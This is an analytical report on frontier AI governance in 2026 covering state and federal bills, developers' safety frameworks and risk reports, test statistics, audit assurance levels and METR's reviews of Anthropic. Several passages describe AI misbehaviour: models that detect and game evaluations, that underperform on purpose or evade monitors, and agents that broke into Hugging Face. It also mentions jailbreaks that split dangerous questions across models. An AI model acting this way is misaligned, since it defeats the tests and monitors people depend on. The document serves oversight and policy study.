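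The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bill, replied that nobody had a reliable standard for who was qualified to test advanced AI. It argued that a standing commission could keep its standards current, while technical rules written into law might be out of date before they took effect.

The Chamber's point about expertise is fair for a commission covering all of AI, but a body that dealt only with frontier models would have had a much more manageable job. The industry's position was also somewhat circular. In 2025 the Chamber and TechNet opposed a related bill, AB 1405, partly because AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no comprehensive standards. They also opposed SB 813, which would have created standards. They could reply that they wanted international bodies to write the standards, but those bodies have no standard for frontier models yet.

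On 24 August 2026 legislators removed the commission and both standards. BSA welcomed the change but still opposed the bill, arguing that California should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification. The Senate approved the final version 37–0, and Newsom signed it on 9 September.

### What the signed law does

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text, which gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating independent verification organisations. Applicants must show their qualifications and explain which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The companies they assess can pay them at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

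No developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard "identified" through this process is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could tell a jury that it had passed such an audit, and the jury could decide how much weight to give this.

BSA had asked for a clause barring the use of a missing audit as evidence of fault. The signed law gives narrower protection, ruling out liability based solely on failure to comply with a standard. Some developers may therefore buy audits as a precaution, which would give the voluntary system some customers.

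The law still refers to standards, but nobody has a duty to write them, so the verification organisations will probably define best practice through the methods they propose and the agency accepts. This is closer to the 2025 plan than to the commission, but without the strong legal protection that consumer lawyers had opposed. It is a reasonable way to build up a profession of auditors, but it leaves adequate safety mostly undefined.

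Newsom also signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), everyone who audits AI systems will have to join a state register from 2029 and follow rules on independence and reporting. This law doesn't require developers to undergo audits either. It sets basic rules for all auditors of AI systems, whereas SB 813 helps customers find auditors with recognised expertise.

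On 18 September Newsom ordered agencies to speed up the audit laws, and Moses gives 1 May 2027 as the date for the verifiers' criteria, eight months before the statutory deadline. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on mandatory verification, auditors working inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals that week for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs. Monitors could see far more than readers of published frameworks can, but they would also need to know what counts as safe enough.

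### Who would define adequate safety in Congress's bills?

No federal law defines best practice for AI safety, and the White House commitment of September 2026 is voluntary. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would have a federal centre license verification organisations much like those in SB 813. Large developers would have to hire one twice a year to check their compliance and assess whether their framework and safeguards were adequate. Licensed private experts would therefore decide much of what counts as adequate, and they could choose whether to use the centre's voluntary standards.

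By early December members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main feature | Who would probably define adequate safety |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Developers and states, unless the regulator blocks a model |
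| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | The regulator, through its approvals |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm to others | The regulator and the courts |

The FRONTIER Act is the closest to SB 53. Hashim and colleagues describe its revised version as a federal floor, with a new category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. Even without written standards, its regulator would need some idea of what makes a model dangerous enough to block. If the regulator never explained that idea, developers would have to infer it from the models that were blocked.

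The MONITOR Act's regulator would have to judge each advanced model in order to approve it before release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants something similar. In a June essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the government should block models that fail "high standards of safety". An AI regulator would start with far less evidence than an aviation regulator has. At first, it might reject models for weak reasons, or approve them because it couldn't say exactly what was wrong. But after a few dozen published decisions, developers would have a much clearer benchmark than SB 53 gives them.

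The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If developers had to pay however careful they had been, courts wouldn't need to define best practice in these cases. Developers would also have a reason to look for safeguards that no standard mentions yet. Liability works less well for a catastrophe so large that the company couldn't pay for it, so the evaluators inside companies would matter most for the worst risks. Most of the draft's measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

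None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. California could still write the safety standards that it removed from SB 813.

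## What documents show that a developer complies?

Most of the evidence that a frontier developer follows the rules comes from four kinds of document that the developer writes itself: a safety framework, a model report, a periodic risk report and, when something goes wrong, an incident report. These can show fairly well whether a company has a process and keeps to it, but they are weaker evidence that a model is safe, partly because a realistic number of tests can only rule out fairly common failures.

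| Document | When it is due | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Before release, with a yearly review | EU AI Office | In California, the framework minus redactions; in the EU, at most a summary |
| Model report | By release | EU AI Office | A system card or transparency report |
| Periodic risk report | Usually every three months in California | California's Office of Emergency Services | Only what the company chooses to publish |
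| Incident report | Within days | EU AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services | Very little; California will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |

### The safety framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical company, drawn mainly from the EU Code and partly from SB 53. Its eight parts cover the risk assessment process, safeguards, standards for testing, monitoring after release, model reports, responsibilities, transparency, and updates to the framework itself.

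The most important part is the list of risk tiers and the safeguards each requires. In METR's example for cyberattacks, a model reaches tier 1 if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The company needs security at RAND's SL3 before it starts developing such a model. Before release, it also needs filters, monitoring for criminal use, and identity checks for customers who want the advanced hacking abilities. Tier 2 begins at challenges that would take the expert 40 hours. It requires SL4 security, and the company must warn government cyber agencies before development begins.

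The template also covers when to check a model's tier. The company runs quick tests each time effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, after each later stage of training, and before giving the model new tools or letting new teams use it. The company also forecasts when its models will reach higher tiers, using probabilities that METR leaves blank for it to fill in.

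METR warns that it doesn't consider the template state-of-the-art or think it reduces risks to acceptable levels. The EU Code requires a state-of-the-art framework, so a company could fill in every heading and still not meet that requirement.

Real frameworks tend to be vaguer than METR's example. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the top cyber tier begins when a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a tier, but the framework omits them, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied its threshold correctly. The Future of Life Institute found in summer 2026 that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds or a clear statement of who decides.

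Companies can withhold parts of these documents from the public. Signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office an unredacted framework, but any public summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards if disclosed. SB 53 lets a company redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

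### Why companies publish two frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary safety policy and a separate document for legal compliance. Since California can fine large developers for breaking their SB 53 frameworks, companies have a reason to move goals they might later abandon out of those frameworks and into a voluntary policy.

The companies give a different reason, which is that the law doesn't match their own view of the risks. Anthropic's compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. Anthropic released it in December 2025 and was the first major AI company to detail its plans for SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary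 and reflects what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

The voluntary policy covers fewer risks. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. In the policy, "catastrophic" also refers to much larger harms than it does in SB 53, such as threats to human existence. The policy goes further than the law in other ways, such as committing Anthropic to publish its overall assessment of risk and to set public safety goals.

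Anthropic released five versions of its voluntary policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The February rewrite was the most important. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it dropped the company's implied commitment to pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, and reduced SL4 security to a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund largely accept this argument and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

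Two months before the rewrite, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their safety commitments. Anthropic explained its change publicly. But the pause commitment was in the voluntary policy, so SB 53's requirement that companies follow their published frameworks apparently didn't cover it.

OpenAI published its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and says the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The new document's top two tiers for biological weapons closely match "High" and "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal computation thresholds, so it can cover a powerful model that the law doesn't cover.

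The newer document also covers harmful manipulation, which is on the EU Code's fixed list of risks. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and gives no tiers for it, although the Code requires measurable tiers. The version the AI Office receives may contain more, because the published document is only a summary for EU purposes. If that version also lacks tiers, the AI Office could find the gap without testing a model.

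Having two documents is defensible, because companies would probably publish fewer safety goals if all of them were legally binding. But anyone who relies on a company's promise needs to check which document contains it. The law still limits what companies can say in the voluntary policies, since a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can violate SB 53 wherever the company makes it.

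### Model reports and system cards

A framework describes a company's plans for all its models, while a model report records what it did with one of them. Under the EU Code, as Samwald and colleagues set out, the report describes the model, how the developer built it, the risk assessment and the safeguards. It must justify the decision to go ahead and identify foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These let the AI Office see whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill, because it refused, or because the testers' software crashed.

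The public usually sees a system card, which many developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. SB 53 requires a similar transparency report by the time of release. Large developers must use it to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They can redact it on the same grounds as the framework.

### Periodic risk reports

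A report published at a model's release comes too late for risks that arise while the company uses the model internally. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before public release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

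To show compliance in California, large developers normally send the state a confidential summary of internal risks every three months. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, these cover all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Each report sets out the evidence and safeguards for each threat, assesses the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also report where it departed from the safeguards described in the previous report, which makes it harder to drop a safeguard unnoticed.

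At least 200 Anthropic employees see the complete report, and the public sees a redacted version. The company can remove material for legal reasons, or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It says it will disclose each redaction and try to justify it briefly.

The policy requires an outside review of a report in only two situations. One is when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are too heavy for outsiders to judge the conclusions. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, asks for one. Anthropic can also invite reviewers, and METR published a review of part of one report in October 2026. Williams and Freund welcome the reports, especially for their coverage of internal models, but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides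 what to redact.

### Incident reports

An incident report should help a regulator understand what happened and whether it could happen again. Under the EU Code, the report should include the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and a root cause analysis. A company can send the basic facts first and add the rest later. California asks only for the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

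The company first has to notice the incident and decide that the law covers it. OpenAI says it detects incidents through automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press. A response team then investigates, and the company assesses whether it must report the incident. This procedure is sensible, but if the company wrongly decides that an event isn't reportable, the regulator has no document to question. Whistleblowers and victims are therefore an important check on incident reporting.

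### Safety cases

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it, and evidence from these documents that supports each step. A good one also lists defeaters, which is what safety engineers call doubts that could defeat the argument. British regulators have long asked the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs for safety cases.

A developer might claim that releasing a model won't significantly increase the chance that someone with basic scientific training builds a biological weapon. It could argue that safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help, and that thieves can't steal the weights and remove those safeguards. As evidence, it might cite thousands of hours of attempts to break the filters and an outside security review.

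This argument could fail in several ways. Someone might discover a jailbreak after release. A user could split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and put them to different models. Hackers working for a state might steal the weights even if criminals couldn't. The developer has to answer each of these doubts with more evidence, narrow the claim, or admit that the doubt remains. For instance, a company with SL3 security should claim protection against criminals but not against the most capable states.

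The EU Code comes close to requiring a safety case for each model, because the model report must contain both a justification and the conditions that would undermine it. OpenAI commits to documenting both. METR's template suggests making a safety case that a model won't sabotage its developer, and having a governance board and an outside organisation approve it. But METR notes that methods for building and criticising such arguments are still limited, especially for misaligned AI.

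Whether a developer has to make a safety case also depends on what triggers the requirement. Under its old policy, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a report on sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, its new policy replaced the commitment to write an affirmative case with a recommendation that all developers make a "strong argument" at a higher threshold. Anthropic argued that the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

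### What can a clean set of tests prove?

Much of the evidence in a model report or safety case consists of tests in which nothing went wrong. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

The rule follows from the chance that a model passes every test by luck. If a model fails at rate *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. With 300 tests, the limit is 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time.

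A developer with 300 clean runs can claim a failure rate under 1%, but not a lower one. A model that fails once in 1,000 runs would pass all 300 about 74% of the time. If one of the 300 runs fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. For a catastrophic failure, a rate just under 1% could be far too high. A developer needs 3,000 clean runs to support "under 0.1%", and three million to support "under one in a million".

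The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A team that tries 300 slight rewordings of one jailbreak may learn little more than it would from a few. Repeating the same tests after fixing the failures may also reveal little, because the developer may have fixed only those examples. If the grader misses half of all failures, the real limit is twice as high.

Attackers make this worse because they don't choose prompts at random. Even if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker also learns from each attempt and looks for the model's weakest point. Testing by experts who try to break the safeguards is therefore more informative than a large set of ordinary prompts, although the experts may miss an attack that someone else finds.

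More tests of the same kind don't help if the model recognises that it is being tested, because the results show only how it behaves in tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any number of them. Anthropic acknowledges that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. OpenAI's middle tier for loss of control includes models that can reliably evade detection across many kinds of evaluation. A model in this tier might hide the ability that put it there, so a low score would be poor evidence that a model is below the tier.

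A developer that suspects this needs other evidence, such as monitoring of real use, tests that closely imitate real work, or research into the model's internal workings. It could also limit what the model can do, so that its case for safety depends less on the model behaving well.

Tests of dangerous abilities have a related weakness, because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. OpenAI therefore treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had done so. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it depends on the company's willingness to accept the burden of extra safeguards.

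### Following one requirement through the documents

A requirement can weaken as it passes from law to company policy to the regulator. One example is the testing of models by outside experts before release.

The EU Code normally requires such tests, with some exceptions, while SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

The company then turns the rule into a commitment. In the document it uses for both laws, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That wording gives California little to enforce, but the EU Code still applies to OpenAI as a signatory.

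The testing can also fall short. The company might give evaluators only two days, or a version with safeguards that hide what the model can do. It might also choose not to use a particular tester. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, notes that Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving access to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no legal way to insist on it. A few days later, Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators.

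Next, the company records the work in its model report. The EU Code calls for any available reports from outside evaluators, which makes it harder to hide a bad result. Readers of a public system card may see only the company's summary, and a statement like "external experts tested the model" doesn't tell them whether the testing took an afternoon or six weeks.

Someone has to read a developer's documents and act on them. The AI Office has few staff for the number of companies it supervises, and California's Attorney General can do little to enforce a framework that contains no definite commitments.

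A short statement sent directly from the evaluators to the regulator would fix several of these problems with little extra work. It could give the dates, the version tested, the access the company provided and any results the company left out of its own report. Contracts with evaluators would have to allow this.

### Making hidden choices visible

Even a complete and honest report can present a judgement as a technical fact. Martino Lena argues that safety documents often do this with companies' decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test, and when to stop testing.

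One of her examples comes from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In tests of dangerous abilities, the model sometimes refused to do a task, which left it unclear whether it had the ability. OpenAI cautiously counted refusals as successes, which could overestimate the danger. A company that counted them as failures would report a safer-looking score for the same behaviour.

The same system card reports that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment, and said it wouldn't accept a further loss of monitorability. Better measurements could show how much monitoring had weakened, but someone would still have to decide how much weakening was acceptable.

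Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points where developers have to make such choices. It could follow the stages of the EU Code, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would record each decision and the principles behind it under the matching entry. The office could then compare companies and question those whose decisions were unusual, but it wouldn't dictate the choice.

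For an entry on when to stop testing, for example, the developer could state whether it fixed the number of runs in advance, how many failures it found, and whether it repeated the tests after making changes. A reader could then tell whether "300 clean runs" came from the test as planned or from the last of several attempts.

Companies might respond with vague text written by lawyers, and a list of choices wouldn't show which ones were good enough. Specific questions would reduce the vagueness, and regulators could set minimum requirements after seeing how different companies answered. The AI Office could start before companies cooperate, since all of Martino Lena's examples come from public documents.

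## What can an independent audit establish?

An independent audit can establish whether a developer did what it said it did, and whether non-public evidence supports its conclusions. With current methods, an auditor has a fair chance of catching mistakes but a poor chance of catching deliberate deception. No auditor can establish that a model is safe enough until someone defines "safe enough". The six companies that have promised the White House they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026 still lack a shared definition.

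### Testing, verifying and auditing

Suppose a developer announces that it monitors all the AI agents working inside the company and catches any that try to leave a test environment. An outsider who can only send prompts to the model might learn whether it can break out, and perhaps how often it tries, but would learn nothing about the monitor, which runs on the company's own systems.

To verify the claim, the outsider would need the monitor's logs and a separate list of every agent that ran during the same period. If any agent on the list is missing from the logs, the claim is false. The outsider would also need permission to stage a few escapes and see whether the monitor flags them.

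The claim could be true even if the practice is bad. For example, the monitor might flag every escape but send the alerts to an inbox that nobody opens at weekends. Auditing the practice means comparing it with a standard, such as a rule that a person must review each serious alert within an hour. The auditor would need to interview the staff who handle alerts and check records of what they did with past ones.

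Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to cover both verification, which they define as confirming a specific claim, and evaluation, which they define as measuring the properties of models or of the organisations that run them.

Most outside scrutiny still consists of tests. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, the interface that customers' programs use. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident judgment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

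In September, Anthropic gave METR more information about Mythos 5.1: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee, and 10 business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible (METR, 2026). METR based its assessment mainly on the company's information and ran only a few tests of its own. The additional information gives a fuller picture of the model, but an evaluator in that position has to accept most of the scores without checking them.

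### Four levels of assurance

A company could describe either two weeks of testing or a two-year investigation as an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusions.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Usually a few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Can catch some errors, mostly about one system |
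| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; unredacted safety cases; staff from several departments | Can catch more errors and assess the company more broadly, but is unlikely to catch fraud |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, more continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any concern | Can catch subtle errors and starts to address deception |
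| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Full understanding of the company's systems, computing hardware and governance | Can rule out significant deception |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards, and asks key staff who reports to whom. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats a sample of the company's own tests to see whether staff ran them as described. The auditor looks for signs that the model underperforms on purpose, and uses statistical signatures to check that customers are getting the audited model.

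A company that trained a secret model on undisclosed chips could probably pass an AAL-1 audit, because the auditor would have little reason to look for the model. At AAL-4, the auditor would try to account for all the company's hardware. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" assurance and don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

They also warn about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws the wrong conclusion about a company from correct findings about one part of it. An auditor might approve the public chatbot while a research version with wider permissions runs internally. A company might secure its API but leave its stored weights exposed, or loosen a filter a week after the auditor leaves. The Hugging Face break-in began in internal tests, so even a perfect audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the problem.

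In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that current practice reached AAL-1 at most. They recommended that level as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They counted METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument.

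Practice has advanced somewhat since then. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, given better ways of protecting trade secrets and more standardised methods. METR's deepest work, at Anthropic, now has some features of AAL-2, but it covers only a few of the risks that a full AAL-2 audit of the company would examine. The best current practice seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, and most outside assessments are probably below that.

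### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access like that of employees who do similar work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation GovAI, explains how this could work for the risks from a company's own use of AI.

METR has tried independent auditing twice. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They also had so much material to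 review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

When evaluators work on site, a company can show them a sensitive system without sending anything outside the building, and they can ask the person who built it about anything odd they find. They will also come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident, so Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, limiting what they can take away, and requiring a cooling-off period in their contracts.

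| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
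| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all of these beforehand |
| What does the public see? | Nothing, a notice that the review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
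| Who hears about serious problems? | No set person, a senior employee, an oversight body, or the government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body; eventually the government if they fail to act |

Under these recommendations, a company that refuses a request for information would have to tell the evaluators why. It could redact sensitive details from their report, but not a finding just because it disliked it. The evaluators would tell readers if a redaction mattered to the conclusions. Where continuous work isn't possible yet, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews as a stopgap. Most companies will probably need the stopgap, given that one of the two pilots lasted three weeks and the other six days.

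Anthropic has come closest to a continuous arrangement. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had started receiving employee-like access by 15 October and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's Sam Altman has made a similar commitment on access.

Evaluators with employee-like access might see a model behave slightly better than it does for the public. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason more critically when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, though the effect was small on average. Evaluators could reduce this problem by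 repeating some tests under ordinary customer accounts.

A company can also employ its own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes internal audit as a management function that gives independent assurance about how an organisation governs itself and manages risk. Internal auditors typically report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check. They work at the company all year and can follow a safeguard from the written policy to the engineer who maintains it, so they could give the board early warning and leave outside auditors with better records. But because they work for the company, outsiders have no particular reason to trust a favourable internal report, so internal audit is best as a complement to outside review.

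### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to argue that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Three of them are that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities (the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing), that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop the damage if a model did misbehave.

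On 20 October METR published its assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They didn't yet have the employee-like access that Anthropic had announced five days earlier. They checked whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, and had no outside standard to apply.

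Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. This is reasonable, because a model that can't carry out a long, complicated plan in secret is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even if it has bad goals and the monitors are poor.

A conclusion that depends on models being weak can quickly become outdated, though, because each new generation is more capable and the safeguards may not improve at the same rate. Limited capability is also hard to demonstrate. METR's tests in June had failed to find the upper limit of what Mythos 5, one of the main models in the risk report, could do. Those tests covered software and research tasks, not covert sabotage, so the results don't contradict each other, but they leave some doubt about how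 much margin there was.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. This second criticism is worrying because a low risk rating is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would get one too.

Access to the internal report let the reviewers see examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable an impression of the monitoring, even if everything in it was true.

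Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor edits during Anthropic's check of the text but changed no conclusions.

Redactions mattered much more two weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

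Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a description of what speeds up AI research could help a rival do the same. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

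The same access let METR check another part of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had reached a similarly split verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. A company could truthfully announce that an independent reviewer agreed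 with its conclusion without mentioning that the reviewer rejected much of the argument.

### The White House commitment

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with President Trump in September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a plan with four points, which in substance require each company to:

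- adopt internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment;
- give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking or gaining improper access to technical systems;
- bring in independent outside auditors or evaluators;
- have an independent committee at board level review reports on the controls.

The White House announced no way to enforce any of this. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters the agreement was a start and not the only thing the companies would do. Duball describes it as a stopgap, since Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse.

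A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. If a company falsely told the public that it had hired an independent auditor, a state attorney general might treat the statement as deceptive. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already includes claims about deceptive safety statements. But the penalty would be for the false statement, so a company could avoid it by hiring an auditor and ignoring the advice.

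In early December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the list that the White House published on 3 December. The list includes SpaceX instead of xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch for safety problems in its models |
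| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal rules on the least those controls must do |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check progress |

As Stan points out, the auditors don't have to finish their work by any set date. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and then receive no findings for a year. The board review is also only an aim, and if it takes place in January, the committee will probably meet before the auditor has much to report.

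### What standard will the auditors use?

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards have to be in place, so an auditor who starts in January could find that the client is still drafting the standards for the audit. Because the standards are internal, each company will write its own, and six auditors could apply six different sets.

Anthropic describes the September pledge as one to work with "auditors or evaluators", which leaves open what they would check. An accountancy firm could check whether a company followed its own procedures, while an evaluation group might spend the same money on testing models. Both would probably meet the deadline, but readers would learn very different things from the two reports.

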